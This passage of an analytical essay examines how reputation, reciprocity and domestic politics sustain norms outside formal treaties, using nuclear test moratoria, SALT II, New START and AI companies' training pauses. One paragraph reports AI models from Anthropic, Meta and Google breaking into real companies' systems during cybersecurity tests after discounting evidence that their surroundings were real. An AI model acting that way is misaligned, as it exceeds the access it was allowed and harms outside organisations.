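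Pakistan asked for a nuclear deal like India's, and the United States refused. The Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed in 2004 to passing technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so India's record seems to have counted. But Washington also wanted India as a counterweight to China and as a market. China itself had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004 despite its proliferation record in the 1980s and 1990s. In June 2016, the Missile Technology Control Regime admitted India on the same record, but the NSG did not. Both groups admit members by consensus, and China belonged only to the NSG, so it could block India only there. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, adds that the end of India's diplomatic dispute with Italy made entry into the groups other than the NSG easier.

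Reputation probably helped make India eligible for a deal, while bargaining explains most of what it agreed to in 2005. India's earlier restraint is weaker evidence for the reputation argument than it seems, and may be coincidence, because India had little to gain from helping other countries build the bomb. Since 2004, a binding UN Security Council resolution had also required every state to control exports that could help others build one. After 2008, India had a lot to lose. Canada, for example, had cut off nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 explosion but agreed in 2015 to sell it uranium. But if suppliers stopped selling because India had broken its side of the deal, that would be reciprocity, even if none of them had changed their general opinion of India.

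The supplier groups have since made it easier for other non-members to build a good reputation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group invites states to declare that they follow its guidelines without applying to join. The Australia Group formally acknowledged Kazakhstan's adherence in 2015 and, according to SIPRI, promised such states access to a broader range of information. In the model, a public declaration adds a promise that the state can break, and the group can withhold the information if it does.

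### When outsiders cannot tell companies apart

Companies can have the opposite problem from the states that Downs and Jones describe, because customers and neighbours often know so little about them that one company's accident damages the others' reputations. The business scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a reputation commons in "Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem" (2002). Like a shared pasture, a shared reputation belongs to no single company, so each has too little reason to look after it.

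In the worked case, suppose that six companies share one reputation, so each bears 2 of the conduct loss of 12. If a breach by one company has an even chance of being discovered, the industry's expected loss is 6, but the offender's is only 1. The offender would therefore skip a precaution that cost 2, even though it would save the industry an expected 6.

The best-studied example is the chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other American chemical companies fell too. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of shared safety and environmental principles. Barnett and King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others less after the programme began. But King and Lenox found in 2000 that members were cutting their pollution no faster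 than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Together the two results suggest that the industry repaired its reputation without changing its conduct much. The programme had no effective way to punish members who did nothing.

King, Lenox and Barnett's other solution is to help outsiders tell companies apart. Self-driving cars show how this can work. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state believed the company had withheld video of the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo, the main competitor, kept expanding and published its own crash data. In frontier AI, scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are meant to allow similar comparisons.

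Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing", August 2026; The Indian Express, "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI", September 2026).

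Outsiders knew which company was responsible each time, but the industry's shared reputation was still at stake, because three companies had failed at the same task and anyone could reasonably wonder whether others had failed and kept quiet. A company that publishes an incident report raises *p* for that incident to 1, and it may also persuade readers that it would report the next one. This second effect depends on readers noticing when other companies stay silent. If they don't, the company that discloses suffers for its candour, while the rest of the industry shares the embarrassment but avoids the work of looking for incidents of its own.

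The three companies were not shunned. All of them signed the White House accord less than three weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure, and in November Anthropic also signed the Paris Call, whose signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Signing these agreements resembles the chemical industry's response to Bhopal, but by September the companies also faced demands for new laws and may have been reacting to those.

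### Do customers, recruits and investors care?

Reputation gives AI companies a reason to follow safety norms only if someone they need treats them worse for a weak safety record. Large customers do not consistently do this. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Within a week the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Much as Downs and Jones would predict, a military buyer may judge that a chatbot's behaviour on social media is weak evidence of its usefulness for other work.

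Investors have been similarly forgiving. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion while governments in several countries were objecting to Grok's sexualised images of real people. Investors might have paid more without the scandal, but nobody can observe that price. Cruise's owner did withdraw money after an accident, but regulators had already taken the cars off the road, so the loss came from more than reputation.

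There is better evidence for recruits. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable future systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Pay, growth and the appeal of a smaller company could explain much of that ratio, which covers all engineers, not only those who care about safety. But skilled researchers are scarce, they can see inside a company before and after they join, and rivals are eager to hire them. For the people closest to the work, *p* is higher than for any customer, and their departure quickly affects the company.

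## Reciprocity

Reciprocity can work between two rivals with nobody else watching, whereas reputation depends on third parties who hear of a breach and trust the offender less. Each rival follows a rule only as long as the other does. The injured side needs no court or treaty to stop complying, so the threat works between states or firms that never joined an agreement as well as between members.

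### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this kind of bargain with the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both inform than if they both keep quiet. Two rival states deciding whether to build more missiles can face the same problem. The payoffs below are on an arbitrary scale.

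| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A builds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

By convention, *T* is the temptation to build while the other holds back (5), *R* the reward for mutual restraint (3), *P* the punishment when both build (1), and *S* the payoff for holding back alone (0). If the two states meet only once, each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore build, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have received from mutual restraint.

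Rivals usually meet again. Suppose that the game repeats, and that each state values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. This fraction is the discount factor. It is low if a government cares little about the future, or if it expects the rivalry to end soon. Suppose also that each state holds back until the other builds, and then builds for ever. Lasting restraint is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). A breach brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

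*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a discount factor of 0.6, for example, lasting restraint is worth 7.5 and a breach 6.5, so neither state gains by cheating.

This assumes that the other state responds in the very next round. If the cheater collects *T* for *k* rounds before the response comes, the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ 0.5, and the states have to care more about the future:

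| Rounds before the response (*k*) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

At 0.6, cheating for two rounds before the other side responds is worth 8.9, so restraint that was stable under quick detection collapses.

The payoffs matter too, as in the tariff game that Downs and colleagues used. If a shallow rule made *T* only 3.5, a discount factor of 0.2 would be enough, but if a deeper rule made it 9, the states would need 0.75. A milder punishment also raises the requirement. Under tit for tat, a strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), a player cooperates first, then copies the other's last move. A cheater can then alternate between building and holding back, and with the original payoffs, a discount factor of about 0.67 is needed to make that unprofitable.

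These conditions can hold without a signed agreement. Reciprocity requires a clear line, so that both sides know what counts as a breach, and visible conduct, so that *k* stays small. It also works best with few players, because one rival's breach can lead all the others to breach too.

Mutual building is also stable, no matter how patient the two states are, because neither gains by holding back alone. The inequality gives the condition under which restraint can last, but it doesn't explain how rivals start to show restraint.

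### Finding a line without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling examined how people coordinate without communicating. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose that place and time because they expected the other person to think of them too, not because either was better in itself.

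Schelling argued that enemies can bargain tacitly in the same way, by settling on a limit that stands out to both. In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and China did not attack American bases in Japan. His best-known example is poison gas. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, whereas "some gas" would leave them to guess how much, where and against whom.

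Tacit bargaining favours limits that both sides easily recognise, such as rivers, round numbers and zero, over finely graded rules. A lapsed treaty can also leave behind a limit of this kind. Nobody would guess 1,550 warheads, but Washington and Moscow both know the number because New START set it. A party that is not bound by a treaty can therefore keep to a limit that only formal negotiation could have set.

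### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the West continued. The United States and Britain continued. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but small tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when test-ban talks would open, if the Soviet Union also stopped. Britain made a similar offer.

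The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the autumn, exploded two more devices on 1 and 3 November. A player using the game's unforgiving strategy would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being and hoped the Soviet Union would do the same, which it did.

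The moratorium consisted of separate announcements, with no text that all the parties signed. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower weakened the American one by declaring that the United States would consider itself free to test from the new year, though it would give notice first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, repeated that his country would not test unless the West did. The United States did not test for the next twenty months, although it had promised only to give notice.

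Coincidence cannot explain much of the pause in nuclear testing. The three powers tested more than a hundred times in 1958, not once in 1959 or 1960, and more than 170 times in 1962. Some lull was likely in 1959 anyway, because all three had hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, but their laboratories still had much they wanted to test.

It was clear that a large explosion would break the moratorium, but small ones were harder to detect and classify. Seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and American critics of the moratorium suspected that the Soviet Union was using this to cheat. No evidence of secret Soviet tests has emerged. With Eisenhower's approval, scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a kilogram of explosive, and decided that these did not count as tests.

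The number of nuclear states also grew. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. Because France belonged to NATO, Moscow complained that the alliance could keep learning from tests while the Soviet Union held back.

On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of some 50 megatons. The United States resumed testing, underground, on 15 September. The quick American response fits reciprocity well, but the Soviet decision does not, because neither the United States nor Britain had tested since the freeze began. By 1958 the United States had tested more than twice as often as the Soviet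 Union, so the freeze preserved an American lead. When Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, the physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would only help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

A series of that size must have taken months to prepare, and the Soviet Union prepared it while its diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Other countries detected the first explosion at once, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962 because its laboratories were not ready. In the game, *k* therefore has to include the time a state takes to respond as well as the time it takes to notice. A state can respond faster if it keeps its own preparations going, but those preparations look to its rival like a plan to cheat.

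### SALT II: an unratified treaty in use

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It set an overall ceiling on long-range missiles and bombers, and lower ceilings on missiles that carried several warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one. During the 1980 election campaign, Ronald Reagan called the treaty fatally flawed, but as president he announced in May 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint".

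Both sides stayed close to several of the limits for years. The treaty allowed 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union deployed 818. In 1985 a new American submarine would have taken the United States to 1,214 multiple-warhead missiles on land and at sea, where the treaty allowed 1,200. The old submarine that Reagan decided to dismantle brought the figure down to 1,198. Such narrow margins suggest that planners on both sides were counting. (The Soviet figure is the weaker evidence, since the negotiators knew Soviet plans when they chose 820.)

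The cuts the treaty required had less effect. It would have obliged the Soviet Union to reduce its missiles and bombers from about 2,500 to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but Moscow did not do so because the treaty was not in force. The parts that both sides observed mostly required them to replace old weapons rather than add to the total. In the game, that corresponds to a low *T*, which even distrustful rivals can resist.

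Reciprocity broke down because the two sides disagreed about what counted as a breach. The treaty allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. Moscow declared one and then deployed another, the SS-25, which it described as a permitted update of an older missile. Washington called it a second new type. Which description was right depended on measurements of the older missile that the two governments disputed. Washington also accused the Soviet Union of encrypting the radio signals its missiles sent during tests, which made such measurements harder. Despite these complaints, Reagan said in June 1985 that he would "go the extra mile" and stay within the limits. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be guided by them. On 28 November it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, one more than the treaty allowed.

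SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, so the United States followed it for almost a year beyond its term. The Soviet Union did not copy the American breach. In December 1986 it said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and neither side then rushed to build more weapons. Real rivals seem more forgiving than the punishing strategies in the game, perhaps because one extra bomber changed little and both sides still wanted a larger deal.

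### New START after February 2026

Russia's promise to respect the New START caps, like Reagan's in 1982, depends on the other side's conduct. Liang reports that Lavrov set this condition and added that Russia had reasons to believe the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits. Officials from both countries had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty expired. The Kremlin confirmed the talks, but Washington did not.

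Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, then denied that the two sides had agreed on anything. "There is no such agreement," he said on 17 February (RFE/RL's *New START*). He added that the limits no longer bound the United States and that decisions about its forces were up to the president and the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), it remained unclear whether the two sides had reached an understanding not to add warheads.

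Relations had not improved by late 2026. In July the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, accused Washington of choosing an arms race by declining to observe the limits voluntarily, according to Vedomosti. On 11 November a summit of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, regretted that nobody had put the Russian proposal into effect, as Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported. Eight days later Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Ryabkov said the next day that the meeting might become a starting point but gave no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, whether two-way or three-way (RIA Novosti).

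Even so, *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026), written on 21 November, describes the Russian pledge as still standing and still without a formal American answer. An American denial does not rule out reciprocity, since tacit bargaining works through conduct, but American conduct is harder to establish. Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and the work could begin in March 2026. In October, the naval officer Andrea Howard wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard 2026) that each submarine still had 20 working tubes out of an original 24. That suggests restraint, but the tubes may have stayed closed only because shipyards are slow and the Pentagon is short of money and staff for its existing programmes.

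The loss of inspections makes the Russian side equally hard to assess. Before the pandemic the two countries made eighteen inspections a year. These stopped in 2020, and Russia stopped exchanging data when it suspended New START in 2023. In CFR's *Nukes Without Limits?*, Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the treaty's negotiations, expects intelligence estimates to widen and commanders to "probably ask for more stuff". Wide estimates endanger reciprocity because a government may respond to the top of the range, which may exceed what its rival has built.

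Satellites can still count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. In the terms of the game, *k* is small for launchers and large for warheads. Warheads were also the category in which Russia was closest to its limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites a US assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States reached that view without inspectors, so it still has some information about warhead numbers, but an assessment that Russia "may have" exceeded the limit is a weak basis for retaliation.

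The Federation also estimates how fast each side could add warheads. The United States could load hundreds onto its bombers within days or weeks. This would not count as a breach, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. The United States could also add perhaps 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. Each side can therefore retaliate, but it may take months to learn that the other has broken the limits.

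Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers as long as the other two do. All three are already below that number. The United States reported 659 in the last exchange of figures, and Lewis estimates about 492 for China. Satellites can check the limit, so the proposal needs no inspectors and suits reciprocity well. Such a limit is easier to keep to than one satellites cannot check, even if it restrains less of what worries people. Lewis concedes that his would leave China free to match the others in warheads.

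### Does ratification strengthen reciprocity?

Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser quoted by CFR, thinks a negotiated agreement adds to an informal understanding because when someone cheats, "there's an understanding that that matters". The political scientist James Morrow tested a similar idea on the laws of war in "When Do States Follow the Laws of War?" (2007). He used data on wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and coded how well each side in each pair of enemies had complied on issues such as poison gas, prisoners of war and the treatment of civilians.

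Morrow found that if one side in a war broke the rules, the other was likely to break them too, and that this link was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. He reasons that when both sides have accepted a treaty, each knows what the other regards as a violation and what response to expect. Ratification by itself did not reliably improve conduct. Democracies complied better if they had ratified, but dictatorships did not.

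States complied best with rules on chemical and biological weapons, which commanders control centrally, and poorly with rules on prisoners and civilians, which any soldier can break. This fits the game-theoretic account of reciprocity, because a government that cannot tell whether a massacre was enemy policy or the act of one unit cannot tell whether to retaliate.

This finding may have other explanations. Enemies may behave alike because they are fighting the same kind of war, and a war for national survival may brutalise both. States that ratify may also differ from those that do not, as they seemed to with the IMF's rules. Joint ratification is also not necessary for restraint. In the Second World War neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the 1925 protocol against gas warfare, and neither used gas on the other, although Japan used it in China, which could not reply in kind.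 The finding still counts against the simple version of the argument, in which signatures make no difference. Signatures are not a term in the inequality, but they may make the line clearer and the response faster, and the inequality includes both clarity and speed.

### Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that the company could improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining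 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait is meant to address the danger that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

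By 5 December no rival had publicly announced a matching delay or waiting period. Rivals have shown some interest in slowing down together. OpenAI staff joined Amodei in signing an open letter in July that asked for tools to pace AI development, and OpenAI as a company also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But supporting a common slowdown is a much smaller commitment for a company than delaying its own training run, and five days is too short to conclude that nobody will follow.

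The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the company keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

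The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes that it would take only six more generations of models to get from the start of runaway self-improvement to a dangerous level of capability (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

Small steps can be a reasonable way to start an exchange. A company loses only two days if its rival doesn't respond, and it can offer more if the rival does. The 14-day wait suits reciprocity better than the delay because it recurs with every new model, which would give each company many chances to see whether the others were keeping to it.

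But Anthropic did not offer an exchange. Lavrov and Reagan each made their restraint conditional with the words "as long as", whereas Amodei announced a delay with a fixed minimum that did not depend on what others did. Anthropic will have held back alone for a round if every rival ignores the delay, and it has promised nothing further if they all match it. A condition would have given rivals more reason to respond. Some companies' safety frameworks do contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

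Amodei relies on a different mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then become interested in the practice. This is closer to reputation, since it works through people the companies are competing to hire. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example leads rivals to copy its pace as well as its precautions. If so, AI companies are already reciprocating by building faster in response to one another.

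### Why AI companies find reciprocity harder

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, after it had begun. Until then, outsiders had no good way of knowing that a run due in November was not taking place. Satellite images can show a data centre and help estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A rival usually learns about a training run when the finished model appears, perhaps six months to a year after the run began. If each round lasts one month, reciprocity with a twelve-month lag requires a discount factor of about 0.94 per month. A company that sees a 7% chance each month that the race will be decided has a discount factor of at most 0.93, however patient it is otherwise.

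It is even harder for outsiders to see whether a company is following a ban on using new models for research, because all of that use happens inside the company. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which is the closest equivalent in AI to the New START inspectors. This access shortens *k* for rivals only if the evaluators may report a breach promptly and the rivals believe them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training, and they make verification a central part of it because the parties do not trust one another.

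The test moratorium had three parties, and one outsider was enough to give Moscow a grievance. Any pause among American AI companies would involve at least half a dozen. Suppose that each of a company's rivals has an independent 95% chance of holding back in a given period. The chance that all of them hold back is 95% with one rival, 77% with five and 60% with ten. Retaliation is also harder to target with more parties. Two superpowers could aim their responses at each other, but a company that resumes training because one rival cheated also gains a lead over the rivals that kept their word, which gives them a reason to resume. American competition law also pushes companies towards tacit signals, because an explicit agreement to slow down could face legal challenge.

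Some AI developers are in China, and pauses by American companies do not bind them. Lifland proposes relying on reciprocity between governments. The United States should pause AI research early, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

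Short leads make it risky to be the first to hold back. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead needs six months to discover that a rival did not match its pause, it finds out only after falling behind. The United States could absorb the Soviet test series of 1961 because it had started so far ahead. AI companies have no such lead, so holding back alone is riskier for them.

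A short lead could instead make restraint easier, since a rival that gains three months by cheating may lose them just as quickly, making *T*, the payoff from cheating, small. That holds as long as rivals can catch up. If companies come to believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead, the gain from one secret breach grows and there are few later rounds in which to punish it.

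## Domestic politics

The people who prepare a secret nuclear test or an unannounced training run know about it from the start, possibly months before a rival government discovers it, and some of them may object. They can resist a breach or punish whoever orders it by voting against the government, refusing funding, resigning or talking to a journalist. They can also write the norm into law or company policy, so that someone has to repeal the law or policy before breaking the norm. Over the years, they can build programmes and careers around the norm, and the people in those jobs will then defend it.

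All of this can happen in a state that never joined the treaty, and the same politics may keep the state out. The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, yet it has refused to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

### How the United States stopped testing

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in October 1990 and France in April 1992. Many members of Congress wanted the United States to stop too, but President George H. W. Bush did not. They attached limits on testing to a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, Bush's home state, and he signed it a month before the 1992 election. The limits, known as the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, stopped all tests until July 1993, allowed a small number until September 1996, and banned them after that unless another state tested.

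In July 1993 President Clinton decided not to conduct the nuclear tests that the law allowed, saying that the arsenal was "safe and reliable" and that a test ban would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

The laboratories that design American warheads had always relied on tests, and Congress listened to their directors. Clinton therefore set up Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship, a programme to maintain the weapons without nuclear test explosions. Scientists inspect ageing warheads, simulate explosions on supercomputers, and run subcritical experiments, which use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these experiments by May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Every year the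 directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report to the president and Congress on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable.

The programme gave the laboratories new machines and a generation of work that did not depend on testing. For the 2026 financial year, the government asked Congress for $4.2 billion for the programme's research and engineering, $1.1 billion more than the year before. In 2024 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

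The legal ban lasted less than twenty months after it took full effect. Under the law's own terms, it ended when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. No US statute has banned underground tests outright since then, but successive presidents have kept the moratorium. An older treaty forbids underground tests above 150 kilotons, and the United States, as a signatory of the test ban treaty, has a limited duty not to defeat that treaty's purpose.

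Some of this restraint may be coincidence. The United States has carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, more than all other countries combined, and a freeze suits the side that is ahead, as it did from 1958 to 1961. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, argues that new American tests would let Russia and China test too and catch up. A government that agreed with him would refrain from testing even if there were no norm against it.

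The United States' lack of a technical need for nuclear tests is different, because the norm helped to create it. Politicians stopped the tests, partly in the hope of a worldwide ban, and the laboratories then learned to manage without them. A rule that was deep when it began can become shallow in this way, as people adapt to it. If the norm disappeared tomorrow, the United States might still not test, and the counterfactual test would count its restraint as coincidence. But if the norm had never existed, the laboratories would probably have kept testing after 1992 and might still need to today.

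### Refusing the treaty and keeping the practice

Clinton signed the test ban treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Opponents doubted that the young stewardship programme could keep the weapons reliable indefinitely and that monitors could detect very small tests. Many opponents were reluctant to defeat the treaty, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote.

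Ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes far more Senate votes than obstructing a nuclear test. If all 100 senators vote, ratification needs 67, while 41 can usually block a spending bill. If the treaty's supporters also oppose testing, and a test needs new money, then 41 to 66 supporters cannot ratify the treaty but can usually stop the test. In 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty.

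A president who wanted to resume nuclear testing might find the money in existing budgets, and can waive many laws by declaring a national emergency. A stronger obstacle is that many people who dislike the test ban treaty have no wish to test. Officials under President George W. Bush argued that the United States did not need formal treaties to restrain its nuclear forces (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025), and his administration kept the moratorium without seeking ratification. The first Trump administration took the same position in 2018. These opponents object to binding the country or to trusting others to comply, and a moratorium that the United States can end at any time requires neither.

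Preparing a nuclear test would also take time. The US government aims to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order, so a president who gives the order late in a term may leave office before the test takes place. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental and safety rules account for more of the delay than engineering does. Opposition in Nevada is another obstacle. The state hosted 928 US nuclear tests, and the federal government has compensated people whose health they may have damaged. In 2025, the state's legislature urged the federal government to keep the testing moratorium.

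Other agreements now face the same barrier in the Senate. IGCC's *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* reports that as American politics has polarised, presidents have turned increasingly to executive agreements and non-binding commitments, which need no supermajority. The United States therefore makes more of its promises without ratifying a treaty, and a later president can drop them as easily as they were made.

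### China, Russia and the order to resume testing

| | Tests | Last acknowledged test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1992 | Signed 1996, Senate refused 1999 |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 715 | 1990 | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, revoked ratification 2023 |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed 1996, never ratified |

Domestic opposition explains little about China's and Russia's positions on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because insiders can hold a government to a norm only if they can refuse it something. China's legislature approves what the Communist Party's leaders put before it, so the leaders have chosen to delay ratification, probably until the United States ratifies. Russia's lower house voted to revoke ratification in October 2023 with no votes against. President Putin presented this as copying the American position and said that Russia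 would test nuclear weapons only if the United States did.

Russia may not have kept to the strictest reading of the nuclear test ban either, even after ratifying it. Since 2019 the US State Department has reported that Russia carried out experiments that released some nuclear energy. If that is right, Russia did so while its ratification still stood. The United States reads the treaty as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, whereas Russia and China may think it permits very small ones.

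On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department is responsible for testing nuclear weapons. Some listeners feared that Trump meant nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not make his meaning clear. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Putin had already promised to respond in kind if any other country tested. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) in *Experts* said that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

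In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official in the Trump administration, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. He said that China hid its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China denied the accusation. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network said that a station had recorded two seismic events on the day of the alleged test, both too small for it to identify the cause.

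On 30 September 2026, eleven months after Trump's order, the government set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled test, the kind that China is suspected of hiding (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the United States was pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites.

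A government that wanted to preserve the moratorium would do both of these things, and so would one collecting evidence to justify ending it. The visits would also replace the treaty's inspections of suspicious sites, which can't begin until the treaty enters into force. The United States has helped prevent that by not ratifying it.

In September 2026 Kommersant reported that 179 countries had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, that Moscow blamed Washington for the deadlock, and that the testing moratorium was now in doubt. The absence of nuclear explosions in Nevada so far is weak evidence that domestic politics stopped Trump from resuming them. He may never have meant explosive tests, and even if he did, a test ordered in October 2025 would be due between October 2027 and October 2028.

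### Do citizens punish a broken promise?

Many theories of international law depend on voters to enforce it. Chilton and Linos explain in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* that, under these theories, leaders have a reason to keep their country's commitments if voters care whether they do. Researchers cannot isolate this effect in real elections because too many other things influence the vote, so they give survey respondents a fictional scenario and vary one detail at random.

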